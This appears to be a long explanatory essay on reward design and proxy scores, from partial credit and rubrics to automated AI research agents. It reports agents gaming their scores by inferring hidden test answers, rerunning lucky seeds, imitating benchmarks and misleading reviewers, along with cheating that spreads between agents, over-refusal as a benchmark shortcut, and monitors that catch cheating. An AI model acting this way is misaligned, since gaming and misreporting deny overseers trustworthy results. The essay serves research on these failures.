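Suppose program A passes four of five tests but uses a method that can never pass the fifth. Program B passes only two but is one edit away from passing all five. If the score is the share of tests passed, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.4, so a loop that keeps one program discards B and never tries the edit that would have completed it. A reinforcement learner that used these scores as potentials would gain 0.8 on reaching A and lose it on leaving A or when the episode ended. Over many episodes, it would learn that A never leads to a program that passes all five tests.

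In the formula S(x) = V(x) + b(x) + e, intermediate credit is part of the bias b(x) unless it matches the candidate's true value. Repeated selection then favours candidates that earn credit easily, as it favoured the exploit in the best-of-n calculation. The theorem's guarantee also does not hold when an evaluator awards partial credit for a finished result and never takes it back.

### Partial credit in program search

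Evolutionary program search still relies on partial credit because it needs to tell failed programs apart. Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve guide *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests. If the evaluator returns no score, AlphaEvolve ignores the program and loses whatever was useful in it.

When a program earns partial credit for each test it passes, one that passes every test still gets the highest score, but the search can get stuck before finding it. If four of the five tests expect the answer "no", a program that always answers "no" scores 0.8, while a sound algorithm with one misplaced sign may score 0. A search that keeps a varied set of programs, rather than only the top scorer, is less likely to discard the sound algorithm.

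Partial credit can change which program wins when the evaluator combines it with another measure. A Google Cloud guide advises expressing even hard constraints as soft penalties that grow with the distance from an acceptable solution. Suppose the score is a program's speed-up minus 0.5 for each failed test. A correct program that is twice as fast as the original scores 2, but one that fails a test and is three times as fast scores 2.5. The guide also recommends penalties as large as −10,000 or −100,000 to prevent reward hacking, which would put the incorrect program last but also hide how close it was to correct. A designer can avoid the conflict by scoring incorrect programs between −1 and 0 according to the tests they pass, and correct ones by their speed-up. Incorrect programs then still receive partial credit but never outrank correct ones.

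### Bonuses that depend on the answer

Another way to limit intermediate credit is to give it only when the final result earns some reward. *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) used such a bonus to train an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. The search engine was sensitive to wording, so the agent often had to rephrase a query many times, and the bonus was meant to encourage persistence. But a bonus for every search, regardless of the final result, could have taught the agent to search pointlessly.

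In their reward, an LLM judge grades the final answer y as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The answer earns 0.9y, and N uses of a tool, such as a search or the opening of a page, add a bonus of

min(0.005N, 0.15) × 0.9y.

The bonus reaches its maximum after 30 tool calls and is zero if the answer is wrong. It raises the reward for an answer by at most 15%, whereas moving up one grade raises it by at least a third. So, apart from separate penalties for bad formatting and repetition, more searching can't make an answer score higher than one with a better grade.

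The condition matters even though the bonus is small, because the training method compares 16 attempts at each question and rescales the differences between their rewards. If all 16 failed and the bonus were unconditional, the number of tool calls could be the only difference left, and rescaling would turn it into a strong signal to search more. With the condition, all 16 get no reward. The condition doesn't solve the problem when all 16 answers are fully correct, because the number of tool calls can again be the main difference. The agent therefore still has a reason to run unnecessary searches on easy questions.

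The trained agent answered 59.8% of questions correctly on XBench, a test of web search, up from 51.1% before training, and gained 3.9 and 2.1 percentage points on two other tests. Nong and colleagues also changed how much of its search history the agent could see. Their main comparisons vary the visible history, not the bonus, so the gains don't show how much the condition contributed.

### Voting among 42 objectives

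Potentials and conditional bonuses both start from a final reward that the designer trusts. In research, the final result is often impractical to measure for every candidate, so an optimisation loop has to use early signs of success, and nobody knows in advance which are reliable. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had LLMs write many objectives based on such signs and combined them by voting.

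Their loop designed solvers for 3-SAT. A solver must set N variables to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause gives a required value for each of three variables, and holds if at least one of them has its required value. The test problems were *planted*, meaning the generator built each one around a hidden solution. The aim was to solve large problems, but testing on them is slow, and a solver that is quick with 100 variables may be hopeless with 1,000.

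Four agents, all running on GPT-5.2, did the work. One set the overall strategy, one wrote objectives, one planned research directions and one wrote solvers. Over the original search they produced an archive of 414 solver designs and 42 objectives, including one written by a person. The loop combined the objectives as follows:

1. Each objective ranks all the designs.
2. For every pair of objectives, the loop computes Kendall's τ, a measure of how far two rankings agree. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.
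3. Each objective i gets a weight proportional to max(median τᵢ, 0) × 0.9^age, where the median is taken over its agreement with all the other objectives, and age is the number of rounds by which objective i is older than the newest one.
4. A design's consensus score is the weighted average of its ranks.

An objective that mostly conflicts with the others gets zero weight, and the weights of old objectives gradually shrink. The strategy agent can also raise or lower individual weights.

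Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra compared ways of scoring by running the search several times from the same solver. They measured progress by the largest problem size, in variables, at which a solver could solve more than half of 100 test problems within a fixed number of steps. The starting solver reached 453 variables.

| Objective that guided the search | Largest size after 56 new designs | Largest size at the end | New designs |
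|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems solved at 320 variables | 453 | 453 | 62 |
| Average-log objective, first run | 453 | 453 | 62 |
| Average-log objective, second run | 453 | 453 | 57 |
| Graded objective written by an LLM | 905 | 905 | 62 |
| Expert objective, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 | 166 |
| Expert objective, second run | 640 | 640 | 166 |
| Consensus without the strategy agent | 905 | 905 | 166 |
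| Full consensus | 905 | 1,280 | 166 |

The first objective was *saturated*, meaning that a solver has little left to gain once it can handle 320 variables. The average-log objective was misaligned because it could give good scores to solvers that fail on large problems. The researchers picked both objectives after seeing such faults in earlier results, so these runs illustrate what a bad proxy does but are not evidence of how common bad proxies are.

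The human-written expert objective fits two curves to a solver's step counts on smaller problems and predicts how many steps it will need at 2,000 variables. Two runs with this objective and identical settings reached 2,560 and 640. Because those results differ fourfold and full consensus was run only once, the table can't show which approach is better on average. The original consensus search reached 1,810. Its leading solver, design 340, later needed a median of about 655,000 steps on new problems with 2,560 variables, while a tuned version of the starting solver had solved fewer than half of them after 25 million steps. But the fastest solver came from the first expert run and needed about 497,000 steps.

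The case for consensus depends more on one design in the archive, design 247, which had been tested only up to 320 variables. Its step counts in that range fitted a favourable curve almost perfectly, so the expert objective ranked it second, above design 340, which had already solved problems with 1,810 variables. The consensus ranked design 247 only 172nd, because many of the other objectives reward results on large problems. Design 247 might have done well on large problems, but the expert objective gave it a leading score before it had been tested on any.

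Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra acknowledge that their method can miss an error shared by most of the objectives, because agreement among those objectives increases their weight. Suppose three objectives share an error and two don't, with agreement of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between them. The median agreement with the other four objectives is 0.5 for each of the three and 0.1 for each of the two, so the faulty group gets 1.5/1.7, or 88%, of the total weight, compared with 60% if all five counted equally.

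In the actual archive, a group of 23 closely correlated objectives held 74% of the weight. The strategy agent's adjustments were meant to guard against shared errors, but they raised the group's share to 90%. The group may be right, but agreement among its objectives can't establish that alone, especially when one language model wrote nearly all the objectives in the archive.

All 42 objectives also scored solvers on planted problems, so reweighting them could not have revealed a bias towards such problems. On hard problems without a planted solution, design 340 and the tuned starting solver both reached only 640 variables. Design 340 needed more steps at that size, about 124,000 compared with 71,000, though it was faster on an easier set.

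### Rubrics as partial credit

For tasks such as medical advice, where no test suite exists, developers often reward a language model with a *rubric*. This is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. A rubric makes the judge's task more specific, but the score is still a judgement of the text and not grounded in what happens when someone follows the advice.

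*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose "tells the patient to call an ambulance" has a weight of 5, and ten minor criteria have a weight of 1 each. An answer that meets all the minor criteria but leaves out the ambulance advice scores 10/15, or 0.67. An answer that includes the advice and meets four minor criteria scores 9/15, or 0.60. Counting the minor criteria only when the critical one is met would rank the second answer higher, much as the condition in the web-search reward stops searches from making up for a wrong answer.

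*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models graded the results independently. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three frontier models rejected.

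With the weak judge, this share of undeserved new credit rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or matched the topic without checking the exact claim.

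The stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they compared them using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

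The rubrics help explain this result. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% depended on checking that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it can be wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and that they trained only once in each setting. Language models, rather than doctors, gave the verdicts that did not use a rubric.

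### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a new random share of the criteria, typically 30% to 50%, at every training step before calculating the reward. They score all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair.

Dropout doesn't change which answers score best on average, but it adds noise, and it adds the most to answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose two answers each score one point above their group's average. One gets the whole point from one criterion, and the other gets a tenth of a point from each of ten equally weighted criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the variance is 0.25 for the first answer's lead and 0.025 for the second's. A trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore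 a less reliable source of reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3-8B's answers during training, and every 20 steps a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers to separate test questions. Using the stronger model as the judge throughout training would have cost 20 times as much. The table shows the scores Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave, as percentages.

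| Criteria dropped | Medical: best score | Medical: average over steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

When no criteria were dropped, the medical score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with no criteria dropped and 16.4 points with half dropped. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few remained to cover every aspect of quality.

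Rubrics often repeat the same requirement in several criteria, which makes randomly removing criteria less effective. If three criteria reward a tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped them together, which improved the results further. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers, scored 27.0 on medical questions, lower than training with no change.

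Dropout removes rubric items at random, so it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, such as a penalty for false claims. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training, and a developer could combine this with dropout.

Stopping training at the peak may be a simpler remedy. In the table, the best scores without dropout were higher than the late averages with dropout, by 1.1 points on medical questions and 10.1 on science questions. Finding the peak normally requires a better judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a substitute. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the frontier models' score. The training judge's score was still at or near its highest when training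 ended.

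## What did automated researchers do when given an outcome score?

Researchers use rubrics and early signs of success as substitutes for results that are hard to measure. For some research problems, a program can measure the result directly by training a model with the proposed method and testing it. In three studies published in 2026, AI agents used scores of this kind to search for better training methods. The agents soon beat the methods they started from, but they also found ways to raise their scores without improving the training.

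### Nine agents and one score

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem, *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes AI agents that looked for better methods of weak-to-strong supervision.

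The teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. In the main task, each example was a pair of chatbot replies, and the model had to pick the one that the dataset marked as better. The agents could train the student on the teacher's choices but had no access to the correct ones. Their score was the *performance gap recovered*,

PGR = (P − T) / (C − T),

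where P is the trained student's performance on test examples, T is the teacher's, and C is the ceiling, which the student reaches if it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% scores 0.75. The score is grounded, because it depends on what the trained student does.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, worked in parallel. Each proposed ideas, wrote code and trained models in its own isolated workspace, and sent the student's predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned the PGR. The copies shared their findings on a forum and could download each other's code.

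Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison is uneven because the two people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones, but it does show that a cheap search can score far higher than a week of ordinary tuning.

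Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing the weight of individual training examples. When the researchers left out these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached less than three times the human score. Several directions succeeded that the researchers had expected to fail. One method scored 0.75 by discarding half of the training examples. It favoured examples whose labels matched those of other examples that the student represents similarly.

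### How the agents exploited the score

Wen and colleagues also prepared a mathematics task and a coding task, in which the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and used that answer. On the coding task, agents worked out which programs came from the same language model and which models' programs were mostly correct. Agents also ran the programs on their own tests and read off the results.

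All of these tricks produce accurate labels, and running a program is an excellent way to find out whether it works. But the research was meant to find methods for situations in which nobody can check the answer, and a method that depends on checking it is useless there. The PGR correctly measured the student's accuracy, but not how that accuracy was achieved.

Other agents exploited the scoring. A *seed* is the number that sets the random choices in a training run, and different seeds give models of slightly different accuracy. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 100 seeds will beat the average by about 0.075. Anyone who reran the method with a new seed would lose that gain on average.

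Agents also inferred some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose or fell. Limiting the number of submissions suppressed these exploits only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours. Looser limits hardly helped, because the agents rationed their submissions and kept using the exploits.

The human researchers did not foresee any of this. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, they detected and disqualified the offending entries. They also used the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to exploit. Even so, the agents could score as many attempts as they liked on the same test examples, so these were not a held-out test, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The winning entry's score of 0.97 came from a long search on those examples and is probably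 somewhat too high.

### Other data, other models

Wen and colleagues applied two of the leading methods to the mathematics and coding tasks to find out how much of the gain was real. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

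A score of 0.94 on a new subject is hard to explain with lucky seeds or leaked answers from the chat task, so the best method must have captured something general. New subjects were also a better check than harder questions from the same subject, because the shortcuts on mathematics and code had kept working on harder questions.

The transfer tests used only small models, but a production trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. The trial's method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, corrects the labels using the student's own leanings, and repeats the process as the student improves. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but its PGR in the study was 0.78, behind another method at 0.93 and the overall best at 0.97. The trial therefore provides little evidence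 about the best-scoring method.

Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because the preferences they measured in the large model were too weak to correct many labels. They tried only one simple way of eliciting these preferences, and a better one might have worked. They still conclude that the agents tend to develop ideas that exploit features of the models and data they are working with.

### Ten problems and several benchmarks

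Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner changed both the task and the scoring in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and *prompt injection* (obeying instructions hidden in a document). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

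Three to five benchmarks measured each problem. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved,

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. The agents optimised the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of c₁ × c₂ × c₃. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of only 0.20, while three shares of 0.6 give 0.60 either way. If any benchmark fails to improve, the whole score is zero.

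The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Before each training run, a monitoring model read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another benchmark for each problem stayed hidden from the agents.

Several of these changes correspond to faults in the April design. The researchers tested only some of them directly, so the table marks which links are inferred.

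| Weakness in April | Change in August | Evidence that the change helped |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated scoring revealed test answers | Agents submit a trained model and never handle the test examples | Inference: the confirmed cheats did not include this one |
| One dataset's quirks could raise the score | Several benchmarks, combined by geometric mean | Direct test: searches on a single benchmark transferred poorly |
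| The same examples chose and rated the winner | A hidden benchmark and a separate audit | Inference: these reveal an inflated score but don't prevent it |
| Agents could pick lucky runs | A monitor looks for resubmitted methods | Weak: this remained the most common form of cheating |
| The score ignored other abilities | A capability check | Partial: it rejected some methods but allowed sizeable losses |

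The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. April's production trial had shown no clear gain at scale, but the August study differs from it in the task, the agents and the size of the larger models, so the better result can't be attributed entirely to the new scoring.

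### What several benchmarks corrected

The best evidence for combining benchmarks comes from searches that used only one. A team of agents working on prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it optimised. On two others from the usual set, its winning method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model 11.9% worse on the other. On the normally hidden benchmark, it closed 69.4%. Someone who checked only that hidden benchmark would have concluded that the method worked in general.

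Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Three teams each optimised a different benchmark, and the typical agent closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark. On benchmarks the teams had not seen, the winners' average change was close to zero. The easiest way to do well on a single benchmark was to refuse more requests of every kind. A separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 95.2% of the gap on average, and those that passed closed 43.1%.

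The capability check was much looser, rejecting a method only if the confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. With a few hundred questions per test, that allows a loss of 11 to 13 percentage points, and a search that maximises safety is not penalised for losses the check allows. The reported methods reduced the model's ability to follow instructions on all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points on five of them. Each loss could be chance on its own, but if rises and falls were equally likely and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. Several runs shared a base model, which weakens that calculation, but the losses still look real.

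Higher benchmark scores were also a limited guide to behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested methods with Petri, an audit in which one language model invents difficult conversations and another grades the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top made little difference. The models may have already learned all they could from the benchmarks, or they may have been too small to become much safer. Only four methods were audited on each of two problems, which is too few to tell which explanation is right. Petri's grades also come from an LLM, although it judges what the model did in the conversation, not a description of the method.

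### People and cheating in the August study

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the researchers chose, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not see a result and try again, while each of the agents' winning methods had the highest of about 150 noisy scores. A single attempt was especially risky because the score was a geometric mean across benchmarks, so failing to improve on one benchmark reduced it to zero. An agent that got a zero could fix the fault and resubmit.

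In a further trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours with about 2,400 examples, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The search optimised the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The result shows that the agent could raise a large model's audit score, but not that it made the model as safe as the released version.

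After the main runs, a monitoring model read the agents' records, including their reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed every flagged case. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One agent reasoned that noise "makes replication the rational move", which is correct when only the highest score counts. Ten agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some did more than one of these. Only one cheating submission reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that was already good.

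The 2.4% figure includes only the cases the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but expects this may not hold for future models. The April study reported no comparable rate, so it is unclear whether the new design made cheating rarer or only less successful.

### Better ideas on average, but no better best idea

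In Anthropic's two studies, the agents learned from earlier results by reading them. The Stanford study *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) compared this approach with changing the model that proposes the ideas.

The proposer, a language model, had two tasks. The first was to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy. The second was to improve the reinforcement learning used to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The proposer described an idea in words, the same model or another one turned it into code, and a cluster of processors ran the experiment. In an evolutionary search, the proposer was given earlier ideas with their results and prompted for variants of the successful ones and for new ideas unlike those already tried.

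| | Starting method | Best found by search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (lower is better) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Mathematics accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

The human results come from a public speed contest and from a class of Stanford students who had the mathematics task as an assignment. The lead of 0.6 points over the best student means little because the search picked its winner from hundreds of ideas using the same validation questions that supplied the final figure. Each idea's score was also the highest accuracy reached at any point in its training. The gain of 21 points over the starting method is far too large for these selection effects to explain. Si and colleagues did not test whether either winner helps on larger models or other data.

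Search made better use of the results than drawing fresh ideas each time (best-of-n). With GPT-5 as the proposer and the same number of experiments, search clearly beat best-of-n on the training-speed task. But search often stopped improving early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the winning mathematics method in the third of ten rounds and then made no further progress. GPT-5 also levelled off, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over many rounds.

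The researchers then used the experimental results as a reward to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas. On the training-speed task, the reward for an idea was 1 divided by the error of a model trained with it for 25 minutes, or 0 if the idea failed to run. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds, but the best reward in each round showed no upward trend. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas in a round were versions of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. Qwen3-30B's reasoning also became shorter, apparently because ideas that came from longer reasoning were less likely to run.

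The size of the rewards helps explain this. The starting method earned about 0.307, and the best idea from the evolutionary search would have earned 0.318. Getting an idea to run at all therefore raised the reward about 27 times as much as going from the starting method to the best known one. If every idea that ran had matched the starting method, the rise in the average would correspond to 80% of ideas running instead of 63%. Reinforcement learning may therefore have raised the average as intended, but still have been the wrong method for finding one outstanding idea.

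A safe kind of idea might always score 0.308, while a risky kind might fail 30% of the time, usually score 0.307 and reach 0.318 once in 100 attempts. Training would favour the safe kind because its average is higher, but 128 risky ideas would have a 72% chance of including at least one that scores 0.318.

The evaluator was also biased against complicated ideas. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran when it wrote the code itself, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote it. A score of 0 could therefore mean that the idea was poor or that the model failed to implement it. Complicated ideas fail more often however many times one tries them, so that part of the error is a bias, although Si and colleagues call such failures noise. Training on the score reinforces the bias.

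During early development, models changed the network several times so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. To protect the score, Si and colleagues fixed the evaluation code and made the network predict one word at a time.

### How often do current models cheat?

Newer models have since replaced the ones that the agents in these studies ran on. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, each variant repeated five times. In December 2026 the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5,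 and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

Gray Swan's rates include behaviour other than tampering with a score. In one scenario, for example, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file another team was using. The rates therefore don't predict how often a model would cheat in a particular research loop, which also depends on how often the loop gives it the chance. Earlier in the year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably admit to it when asked.

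Even a low rate of cheating matters in a long search. If each attempt had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, a search of 150 attempts, about the usual number in the August study, would have a 70% chance of including at least one cheat. At 4.1% per attempt, the chance would be 99.8%. A cheat that fools the evaluator could score higher than the best honest method, so a model that cheats a fifth as often is not five times safer in this setting.

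### Cheating that spreads

That calculation treats attempts as independent, but agents in a research loop usually see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when some of that work is dishonest. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, mostly running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed it, or report the fault.

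When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Because agents in those teams produced the record themselves, Vaid also planted cheats in records to isolate their effect. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

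Telling an agent how the evaluator works can be enough to make it cheat. GPT-5.6 Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view came largely from one sentence in the instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when they read this sentence. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence.

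Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw them also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may look like permission, which fits the finding that a note reversing the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Any visible cheat also shows agents how to pass the test, which would explain why agents still copy rejected ones.

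In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of that difference may arise because problems that were easier to cheat on would produce more cheats everywhere. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheats after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

Agents did not always keep cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

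Vaid's problems are an extreme case, because no honest solution could pass the tests. In most research loops, agents can improve the score honestly, and cheating did not become common among the August study's agents even though they shared a forum. But a loop that shows agents the highest-scoring earlier work, as evolutionary searches do, creates much the same conditions once a single cheat has passed the evaluator. Hiding that work can also make results worse. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a single run on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap, down from 23.3%.

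## What does it cost to ground an evaluator?

Anthropic's agents and the Stanford models could try hundreds of ideas because each test needed only a short training run on a small model. Few goals are that easy to measure. Besides paying for each measurement, grounding an evaluator can mean waiting years for a result, running thousands of attempts to see a few successes, putting people at risk, and building a separate system that the optimiser can't reach.

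### The price of one measurement

The table shows the cost of testing one candidate in five settings. The bug-fix figures come from *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), the database figures from *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), and the robot figures from *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026). The drug figures, in 2018 dollars, come from *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US health department.

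| Candidate | Grounded test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for a software bug | Run tests written for that bug | $0.001 per fix, after $0.50 to write the tests |
| Database program | Measure its speed under different loads | About 4 hours |
| Reward function for a robot | Train a simulated robot with it and count successes | Hours |
| Drug, before human trials | Laboratory and animal studies | $11.8 million and 31 months |
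| Drug, Phase 3 | On average 2.66 trials with 630 patients each | $89.3 million and 38 months |

For software, the expensive part is writing the tests, which Raghavendra and colleagues had an AI agent do. They also tried an evaluator that doesn't run the code. An agent writes a checklist for each bug, and an LLM grades every proposed fix against it. Writing the checklist costs about $0.25, and grading each fix costs $0.003. With 16 fixes per bug, the total is $0.52 for the tests and $0.29 for the checklist. Each additional fix costs less to test than to grade, so the tests are cheaper overall beyond about 130 fixes per bug.

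Zheng and colleagues take four hours to test each database because they measure it at several levels of load, so a search that runs many of these tests takes weeks. Measuring at one level would be faster but would give the agent less information about why a design is slow. The evaluator also needs to measure more than speed. One of their searches spent its $50 budget and produced a fast data store that silently lost updates.

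Drug companies don't publish what laboratory work costs for each candidate, so Sertkaya and Berger estimated it from the ratio of early to clinical spending in an older study. They calculated the Phase 3 cost more directly, by multiplying the number of trials by the number of patients in each and by about $53,000 per patient.

### Delay, rare successes and harm

Some results take years however much money is available. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. On 9 September 2026, the company announced that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial had received a dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 if things go well. An optimisation loop that waited for approval decisions would complete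 two or three rounds in a decade, while a loop with a four-hour test could complete 42 in a week. A company can test many drugs at once, but it can't use the results to design better ones until the patients have finished their treatment.

Even this trial measures a proxy. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, it will compare how fast 320 patients at 47 centres lose forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Patients also want to live longer and feel better, but it would take more time to show whether the drug helps with either. An earlier trial with 71 patients gave results after 12 weeks. Capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams a day and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, but 12 weeks is too short to show whether the gain lasts.

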